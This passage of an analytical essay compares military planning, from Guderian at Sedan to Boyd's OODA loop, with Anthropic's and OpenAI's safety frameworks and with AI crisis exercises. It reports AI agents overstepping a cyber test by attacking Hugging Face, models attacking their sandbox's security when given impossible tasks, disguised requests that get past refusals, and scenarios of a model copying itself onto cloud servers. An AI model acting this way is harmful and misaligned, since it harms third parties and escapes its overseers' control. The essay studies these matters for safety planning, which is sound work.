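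Guderian had decided to turn west before 14 May, although the turn looks more like improvisation than the crossing does. In March he had told Hitler that he would carry on westward unless someone stopped him. At 22:30 on 13 May he ordered the 1st and 2nd Panzer Divisions to turn west after reaching the objectives in the planning study, with the 10th covering the left flank. The next day he asked the staff of the 1st whether the whole division could turn towards the Channel or whether part should stay to guard the southern flank. Its senior staff officer answered with one of Guderian's own sayings, "Klotzen, nicht Kleckern!", roughly "in strength, not in driblets", and that settled it. This is a strong example of people deciding quickly because they already think alike, but Guderian was choosing only when to turn and in what strength.

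He also took a risk he did not fully understand. The French were assembling two reinforced corps to the south, and according to Weapons and Warfare, he would hardly have left the bridgehead so early if he had known. The gamble worked because this second French attack came even later than Lafontaine's.

According to Guderian, a late change of plan would have hurt the Germans had it been carried out. He and the air force general Bruno Loerzer had agreed during the exercises to attack the French guns continuously, so that the crews would keep taking cover. On 12 May Kleist and another air force general replaced this with a single massed strike and refused to change it back. The next day Loerzer's aircraft flew the rehearsed pattern because the new order had reached him too late.

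Boyd disliked the US Army's doctrine of "synchronization", which means planning actions so that they take effect together. The Marine Corps Association's *Guderian and Synchronization* argues that the Meuse crossing does not fit that doctrine. The orders for 13 May suggest that it did, since they include a timetable matching air attacks to ground movements from 08:00 until after dark and a fire plan that changed at 15:00, 15:50 and 16:00. The article's case is better for the days that followed, when Guderian says he had no instructions for going beyond the bridgehead and made his own decisions all the way to the coast.

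### Boyd's critics and defenders

Jim Storr, a former British Army officer, argued in *The Human Face of War* (2009) that armies watch, interpret and act continuously and make decisions only occasionally, so a commander has no enemy cycle to get inside. Boyd's defenders reply, correctly, that he never drew the simple circle Storr attacked. But Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* reports that Boyd still described the four steps as a linear sequence in 1989 and sketched the loop only in the 1990s, so Storr's reading was reasonable. Boyd's 1995 diagram, with its shortcuts between steps, meets much of Storr's objection. But once several things happen at once, it is no longer clear what an army should time to find out whose loop is faster.

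Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* defends Boyd by imagining a side that acts fast but in the wrong direction, which helps its opponent. It argues that Boyd would say the opponent had the quicker loop, because it controlled the pace and shape of events. This saves the theory, but if the side in control counts as the quicker one, the claim that quickness brings control cannot be wrong. To test the claim, a historian would have to judge both sides' speed and understanding from evidence that predates the result, such as the orders and intelligence reports of 12 May.

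In *The Blind Strategist* (2021), Stephen Robinson attacks Boyd's use of history, arguing that Boyd relied on the British writer Basil Liddell Hart and on the post-war memoirs of German generals, who had reasons to exaggerate their own skill. Guderian's memoir is hard to reconcile with his own orders. He writes that he was astonished to see the aircraft follow the rehearsed pattern at four o'clock on 13 May, but his order that morning had told the divisions to expect eight hours of rolling air attacks. He also remembers flying back from Kleist's headquarters at dusk to prepare the orders, though the first is timed at 17:50, hours before sunset in May. His staff may have started without him, which would be even better evidence for preparation than his own account.

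Boyd's reliance on slides makes his history harder to check, as Small Wars Journal notes in its review of Osinga's study. A theory illustrated with bad examples needs other support, though the examples don't prove it false. In a passage quoted in Dan tdaxp's *A History of the OODA Loop*, Osinga partly accepts a different criticism, that Boyd only synthesized existing theories.

Other critics think the loop fits a dogfight better than a campaign. A pilot does all four steps himself, his aircraft responds at once, and he sees the result within seconds. An army has to pass each step between people and wait for its troops to move. Major Robert Polk, in *A Critique of the Boyd Theory*, asked whether the theory was relevant to the US Army and found that most services other than the Marine Corps had borrowed only the four steps, as a way to describe command. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving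 the OODA Loop for Strategy* argues that identifying the right problem matters more to strategists than deciding quickly.

Boyd's admirers can accept most of this. In *On War #235 John Boyd's Book*, William Lind, who worked with Boyd for about fifteen years, agrees with Osinga that the loop does not sum up Boyd's work. Colin Gray, a British scholar of strategy whom Hammond quotes, praised the loop for its "elegant simplicity" and wide use, and thought it qualified as a grand theory. The emphasis on orientation seems sound, and it explains Sedan better than speed does, but it gives little guidance on how much of a campaign to plan.

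### When quick reactions are enough

An army's response time includes both making a decision and carrying it out. Suppose Lafontaine's tanks had needed three hours to reach the Germans after he gave the order. With nine hours for the decision, the response would have taken twelve, and halving the decision time would have shortened it by more than a third. Now suppose a commander needs truck companies that take six months to raise and ship, as in Normandy. Halving a nine-hour decision then shortens the response by about 0.1 per cent. He can get the trucks in time only if somebody ordered them before the need was certain.

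Quick choices also suit moves that are easy to undo. If a patrol leader has a 30 per cent chance of picking the wrong road and would lose an hour by turning back, his expected loss is 18 minutes. He would be foolish to spend two hours making sure. If a staff has the same chance of unloading a corps at the wrong railway stations and would lose ten days, its expected loss is three days. It could reasonably spend a day on study that removed the doubt.

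Trial and error works if results come back fast. If one of ten methods will succeed and nobody knows which, a commander who tries them in turn will need five and a half attempts on average. That takes an afternoon if each attempt lasts an hour, but almost half a year if each lasts a month, and the enemy also learns during that time. Prior study that rules out five of the methods cuts the average to three attempts.

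Quick thinking cannot supply equipment that was left behind. In its order for the crossing, the 10th Panzer Division allotted its two attack groups 155 small inflatable boats and 75 large ones. The division had carried them through the Ardennes because someone had worked out beforehand that it would need to cross a river under fire without waiting for the infantry. Without the boats, Guderian could not have got the division's attack groups across, however free he was to make his own decisions.

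Fast adaptation also gets harder as the number of parties grows. Three commanders have only three relationships to manage and can agree on a change of direction in a short conversation. Among twenty organisations there are 190 relationships, and a sudden change by one organisation can upset arrangements the others have already made. A shared outlook reduces the need to talk, but Slightly East of New's *Auftragstaktik in one simple diagram* ties that outlook to mutual trust and an ability to read one another, which strangers do not have.

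When many parties are involved, slower decisions can even save time overall. In a 1995 study of carmaking, Allen Ward, Jeffrey Liker and colleagues found that a company could design a car faster by delaying decisions until it was sure it would not have to reopen them. Each department could then build on the others' work without redoing its own. This applies only partly to armies, because an enemy can attack while they are still deciding.

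## How have AI companies' written safety plans fared as events overtook them?

Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are plans for dangers that their models did not yet pose. A framework lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the protections the company will add if tests find those abilities. The companies plan early because they may not have time later. They would have the least time in the AI critical period, also called crunch time, which is the months or few years just before or during the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

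People disagree about whether that period has begun. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself and build its own successors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, says its writer has heard such warnings since 2019 and thinks they mostly help to sell shares.

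Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) includes a test for something close to the start of the critical period. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic reworded the test twice between February and July and admits that it is hard to pin down, so the critical period could be well under way before the company agrees that it has started.

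### A promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of the policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely copied from the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and put its own models at level 2. The company divided its planning much as Moltke had, describing level 3 in detail and leaving level 4 for later because anything it wrote so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time".

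Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", where "scaling" meant making models more capable. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

To avoid training a dangerous model by accident, Anthropic built in a margin. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It wanted the tests to raise the alarm at a sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would just miss the alarm at one test and be four times further on at the next, which would put it at

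4 × 1/6 ≈ 67 per cent

of the dangerous level. This works only if the tests can measure how far away the danger is, and within about a year Anthropic found that they could not. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. In October 2024 the company dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month testing interval to six months.

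The plan for level 3 held up better. In 2023 Anthropic expected the level to matter within a year or two, and it switched on the protections 20 months later, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build better filters for dangerous requests. This is the company's own assessment, but it is plausible because the policy gave engineers something definite to build before any model needed it.

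### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause. The company had edited the new text four times by July. The table compares the July edition with the original.

| Question | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if protections are not ready? | Pause training or delay release | For models that cross the automated-research threshold, delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all close competitors have strong protections |
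| What if competitors carry on without protections? | Pause anyway, except in an extreme emergency | No promise, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing |
| How does the company judge danger? | Mainly by tests chosen in advance | By written arguments about the risk |
| What are the plans for future protections? | Requirements for further training | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |

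Anthropic says that several of its expectations failed, including that a model would either clearly cross a threshold or clearly fall short. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

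The company had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became visible, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The company had come to think that later levels would need some protections that no single company could provide.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the argument that if one developer pauses and the others do not, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. By contrast, a footnote to the first version, in 2023, ruled out using the danger of other companies' models as an excuse for the danger of Anthropic's own.

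Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on what that company would otherwise have done. Its new models add risk, but its safety research and its influence on others may reduce it. Nobody can measure either effect. Anthropic's argument for continuing may still be right, but the company is badly placed to judge it alone because it makes money if people accept it.

When Anthropic launched the policy, it wrote that it hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to be safe. It wrote no plan for what to do if rivals and governments did not follow, apart from a clause about emergencies. American planners made a similar omission before the occupation of Iraq.

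By its own account, Anthropic had never had to choose between pausing alone and racing on, but it withdrew the promise because it thought that choice was coming. Good planners abandon a failing assumption, preferably before a crisis. But people rely on a promise because they expect its maker to keep it even when that becomes difficult. The policy was both a plan and a promise, so the two sides of the argument that followed often failed to address each other's points.

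### Had Anthropic bound itself?

An Anthropic insider defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post argues that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It grants that readers could easily think Anthropic was binding itself in advance to keep its commitments. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the post also appeared, replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly that in person more than a dozen times.

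The early texts only partly support the defence. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. But the emergency clause concerned a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, that was about to cause a global catastrophe, which is much worse than ordinary competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

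Other critics were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The AI Safety Newsletter wrote that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now had a robust commitment against releasing AI it judged highly dangerous.

If company accounts are true, Anthropic kept delaying its work after dropping its promise to do so, and the headline of Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* went too far. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. On 30 November the company announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend).

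The blog's main complaint is that outsiders can't verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The best evidence is the company's October filing for its stock-market listing, which mentions a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. Secrecy would also complicate the collective pause that Anthropic called for in June, since the company itself conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

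### OpenAI's summer

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The April 2025 version has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model rated High before releasing it. For a model rated Critical, OpenAI must also have protections in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

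| 2026 | Event | Had the framework provided for it? |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a test | Poorly; its rule for protecting development began at Critical |
| After the attack | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | In spirit; OpenAI wrote new conditions for its largest runs afterwards |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is Critical in cybersecurity | Yes |
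| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | Only in part; the run had to meet the new conditions |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges it safe enough to release | Yes |

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that had advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy as ARC Evals, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

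OpenAI's framework relies on tests to reveal dangerous abilities, but here the harm happened during a test. The framework's rule about development did not apply, because OpenAI had not rated any model Critical as of July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra, the first model to get that rating, played no part in the attack. The company also says later tests indicate that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack. If so, OpenAI already had effective safeguards but had not applied them to its own testing.

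OpenAI then stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back larger runs for longer, and had to work out the safety conditions for restarting them in the meantime. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, promised stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Axios reported that OpenAI had decided to rewrite its safety rules. Two weeks later OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework to rate Astra, so it made its next big decision without waiting for new rules.

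### A level prepared in advance

The framework worked better for Astra. OpenAI had already defined Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help or, given only a goal, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems. OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might qualify, one day after reaching that conclusion. The company took another 25 days to confirm that it did. Specialists watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks.

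Earlier preparation probably sped up this response. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February and had strengthened its safeguards with each release. It could also restrict Astra's most advanced abilities to a small group of testers at first, then widen access through Daybreak, its existing programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) confirms the plan but relies on OpenAI for the assessment behind it.

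It is less clear that the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests that people had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten such attempts, and each had an independent chance of success, the chance that at least one would get through is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses defences besides refusals, including filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts. The framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

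The company also built a test from the July attack. It gave models very hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. Building a test from an accident is a sensible way to learn from it, but the results mostly show that Astra is unlikely to repeat that particular accident.

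### Who checks

Almost everything known about whether the two companies followed their plans comes from the companies themselves. A group of OpenAI's own leaders oversees the framework. Anthropic has disclosed some of its lapses, such as the late tests of 2024, and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Under the July policy, Anthropic must have an outside expert review a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. About once a year, another outside reviewer is to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

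## Which military lessons carry over to an AI critical period?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks for their own models. In an AI critical period, governments, researchers and rival companies would also have to make decisions, perhaps within months. Some writers want all of them to prepare now, while others expect later planners to do it better.

### The case for preparing now

In *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, Eli Tyre (2021) considered the claim that people will do most of the work of aligning AI in the last few years before the deadline, and asked what anyone could do now to help those later researchers. They would need jobs where AI companies used their work, and knowledge of fields they would no longer have time to study. They would also need practice at picking up new tools, which he expected to appear at least once a month. He suggested spending a week or a month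 each year working without regard to cost, to learn which expensive help is worth buying in an emergency.

His list is mostly training and rehearsal, with hardly any plans. One commenter proposed fire drills, in which a group pretends that a company has announced a powerful system and will demonstrate it in a week. Colleagues had discussed the idea but never held a drill. Another commenter asked who would declare that the critical period had begun, since people could waste much of it arguing about whether it had.

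RAND studies crises that might follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Its *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding that the tools and plans for a crisis "must be developed long before that crisis arrives". This was true of the trucks in Normandy but less true of Kyiv, where volunteers flooded a river valley on a businessman's suggestion.

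In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why time might be so short. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade, while people and institutions speed up much less. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

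### The case for waiting

The contrary view is that later planners will know more and have far more help. On this view, preparations other than alignment are wasted if misaligned AI takes over and unnecessary if AI is aligned, because people can ask it to solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse present this argument in order to answer it, but their own figures strengthen it. They estimate that once AI research effort equals that of all human researchers, it would keep growing at least 25-fold a year on current trends. A year later, AI could do as much research in about two weeks as humans do in a year, if thinking were the only constraint.

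Usually something else holds it up as well. Suppose a treaty takes 24 months, six for analysis and drafting and 18 for negotiation and ratification. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the treaty still takes

6/10 + 18 = 18.6 months

Searching for new drugs by hand is different, and MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that more of it now would achieve little. They would prepare early in four situations:

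- The trouble may come before the help. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a government before better AI exists to prevent it.
- Early rules may last. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, for example.
- Some work has a long lead time, such as building institutions, training people or replacing leaders.
- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

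The point about early rules is also a reason not to rush, because a precedent set in ignorance can last as long as a wise one. But waiting risks setting the rules too late. *Foundational beliefs*, an essay on AI safety strategy from April 2026, adopts a forecast of a 25 per cent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and a 50 per cent chance that it arrives by the end of 2029. If that forecast is right, a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, starting in late 2026, has between a 25 and 50 per cent chance of coming too late.

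### Borrowing from the armed forces

Several recent writers on AI use military planning as their model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American-led project should have crisis plans as detailed as the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the general US plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. The crises include an emergency pause in training, a threat of attack from a nuclear-armed rival, and a coup by insiders. Moltke's distinction applies to these plans. The project could plan a pause hour by hour, because it would be shutting down its own machines. The course of a crisis with a rival depends on what the rival does next, so most of the detail in a plan for one would probably be wrong after the first exchange of messages.

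*AI risk agility plans v0.1* opens with Eisenhower's saying and compares copying another government's plan to copying homework. The comparison seems right for knowledge and relationships, which come from doing the planning, but a legal power is easier to copy from a neighbour.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. Defence planners use capability-based planning to ask what their forces must be able to do across many possible futures, instead of preparing for the most likely one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

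Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyber attacks using AI. They varied three features within each class to create a range of scenarios, then rated the capabilities a government would need. They had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they treat the resulting ranking as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most selection rules. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing an AI system already in use.

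In some loss-of-control scenarios, a government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities and had no substitute for any of them. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

This is the problem of the twenty-step plan again, and a good reason to look for substitutes before a crisis.

### What happened in the exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND. Players acted as senior American officials advising the president. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

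The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they thought the United States should prepare to forestall a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a coalition, and if it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They could hardly do all of these together. But they found some steps that made sense in every case, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating possibly compromised data centres. They also wanted a detailed response plan and thought the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

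Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran a similar exercise with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the officials' own government had backed the model's developer. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk. In the second turn, an equally capable model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single developer.

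These exercises are good evidence of what unprepared officials find hard, although only about a third of the 50 players in the American runs had served in government, and only the last run consisted entirely of officials. The exercises can't show that a plan would have helped, because no group had one. RAND could test this by giving half of its groups a prepared plan. If judges who didn't know which groups had the plan approved 70 per cent of the prepared groups' responses and 50 per cent of the others', about 93 groups of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has already run hundreds of simulations, so a trial of that size looks feasible.

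### Do the five benefits still apply?

Having resources in place helped armies when those resources took a long time to get and were useful in more than one outcome, like the destroyers off Omaha Beach. Backup systems for water and power meet both conditions, and so do secure communications. Forethought adds civil servants' access to AI. In 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best models, and changing the rules and training staff takes time. A filter built around one model's weaknesses is less useful to prepare in advance, since the next model may not share them.

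Knowledge of a problem stays useful while the problem stays much the same. Guderian attended a course in Sedan in 1918, and the river there was the same when he crossed it in 1940. A researcher who learns the quirks of one year's AI models may find that the next year's models don't have them. Knowing how a ministry reaches decisions should be useful for longer. Tyre's advice to practise learning new tools makes sense because knowledge of particular tools can go out of date, though he offered it as brainstorming and had no evidence of how much practice helps.

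Prepared options helped Eisenhower because everyone accepted that he would choose among them. A company can also prepare options for its own models, as OpenAI did for models it rated Critical. But in a wider crisis, several companies and governments may each control part of the response. A government also needs the legal power to use an option. In the European exercise, any option aimed at FlowGPT's developer would have been much less useful by the second turn.

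Explicit assumptions are easy to write down but hard to check in an AI critical period. Eisenhower could ask a forecaster whether aircraft would be able to fly. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a sign that the explosion of AI progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. That would prevent some disputes, but someone would have to measure AI's share of the work, and AI companies hold the data. Anthropic has already had to reword its own test twice. The American planning of 2003 shows that even when an assumption clearly fails, knowing this is little use to a staff that has prepared no alternative.

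Working relationships helped where people stayed in their posts and wanted the same thing, and neither is certain in an AI critical period. Most of what Garner's staff learned about Iraq was lost when they left, and ministers and chief executives also change. One commenter on Tyre's post guessed that groups of two to four people who trust each other could achieve much more together, and should form before the crisis. This is plausible within one organisation. Between a regulator and a company, familiarity may get calls answered sooner, but it won't make the company volunteer facts that could cost it money.

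### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Scattered paratroopers could act on a shared purpose because they belonged to one army. No commander can set a purpose that binds OpenAI, Anthropic and the governments of China and the United States, so they would have to coordinate partly through agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse want states to agree on sharing power before anyone has won. A guaranteed fifth of the gains is worth as much on average as a one-in-five chance of all of them, and it removes the risk of ending up with nothing. But a state that has won would gain by breaking the agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that such promises are very hard to make credible. A company can drop even a promise it made on its own, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

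Planners also have no earlier critical periods to study. Exercises are a substitute, but they depend on their designers' guesses about how the world works. In the war game before Midway, two of the ships later lost in the battle were sunk, but by a different type of aircraft. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face are real cases and worth studying closely, but they are much smaller in scale.

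An AI critical period may not allow a second attempt. The Allies failed to take Caen on the first day but could keep attacking until July, whereas people might never recover from losing control of a powerful AI. In that case, trial and error is safe only for the lesser failures that come first. Tyre hoped that researchers would have systems capable enough to fail in instructive ways while there was still time to learn. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States put avoiding disaster first and keep its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes. This approach suits irreversible decisions, although a rival may take advantage of the delay that caution causes.

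Moltke knew he was fighting Austria, but in an AI crisis the opponent may be a rival state or an AI system, or there may be no opponent if the cause is an accident or companies racing each other. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges military leaders not to treat AGI as an extension of existing arms races. An AI opponent might also have read any plan that its makers or a government had published. Keeping the plan secret would reduce that risk, but the Russian army's experience in 2022 showed that people carry out a plan badly when they have not seen it.

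### How fast a plan ages

METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. If the length doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

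2^(*t*/*d*)

With *d* = 4, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles three times a year, an eightfold increase. A year-old plan is therefore based on AI that could handle tasks only one eighth as long as AI can now. The last column of the table uses a doubling time of seven months, roughly METR's figure for 2019 to 2025.

| Age of the plan | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months |
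|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times |

A government would have to revise its plan every four months to keep it accurate to within a factor of two. If each revision took six months to approve, it would already be off by a factor of nearly three when it took effect.

Planners can prepare for the AI they expect in two years. But if they expect 64-fold growth by then and the pace slows to a doubling every seven months, they will have overestimated the growth by a factor of six. Supply planners in Normandy overestimated the speed of the advance at some points and underestimated it at others.

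The trend is also least certain for the most capable models. METR cautioned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, and the strongest model it had tested had already reached that length. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Planners can use the calculation to estimate how soon they should recheck their beliefs about AI, but not to predict which of their measures will fail.

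### What stays put

Moltke's staff could plan from a map because the rivers would still be there. In an AI critical period, the nearest equivalents are probably institutions, legal powers, hardware and people, which change more slowly than AI models. Hardware is still not very stable. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the growth came entirely from new sites, a year-old list of data centres would miss 60 per cent of that computing power. But a large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to move, so a government can at least find out where the next ones will be.

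Mengesha and colleagues give an example of planning around these slower-changing things. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what law would let it order the cloud company to shut the machines down. The answer to the first question may soon be out of date, because a more capable model could be better at hiding, but the other three answers depend very little on how the model works.

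Institutions are useful to plan around partly because they change slowly, but that also makes it a bad idea to put off building or reforming them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away. If a new agency with trained staff takes three years to build, officials who wait for a risk to enter the assessment will start at least a year late.
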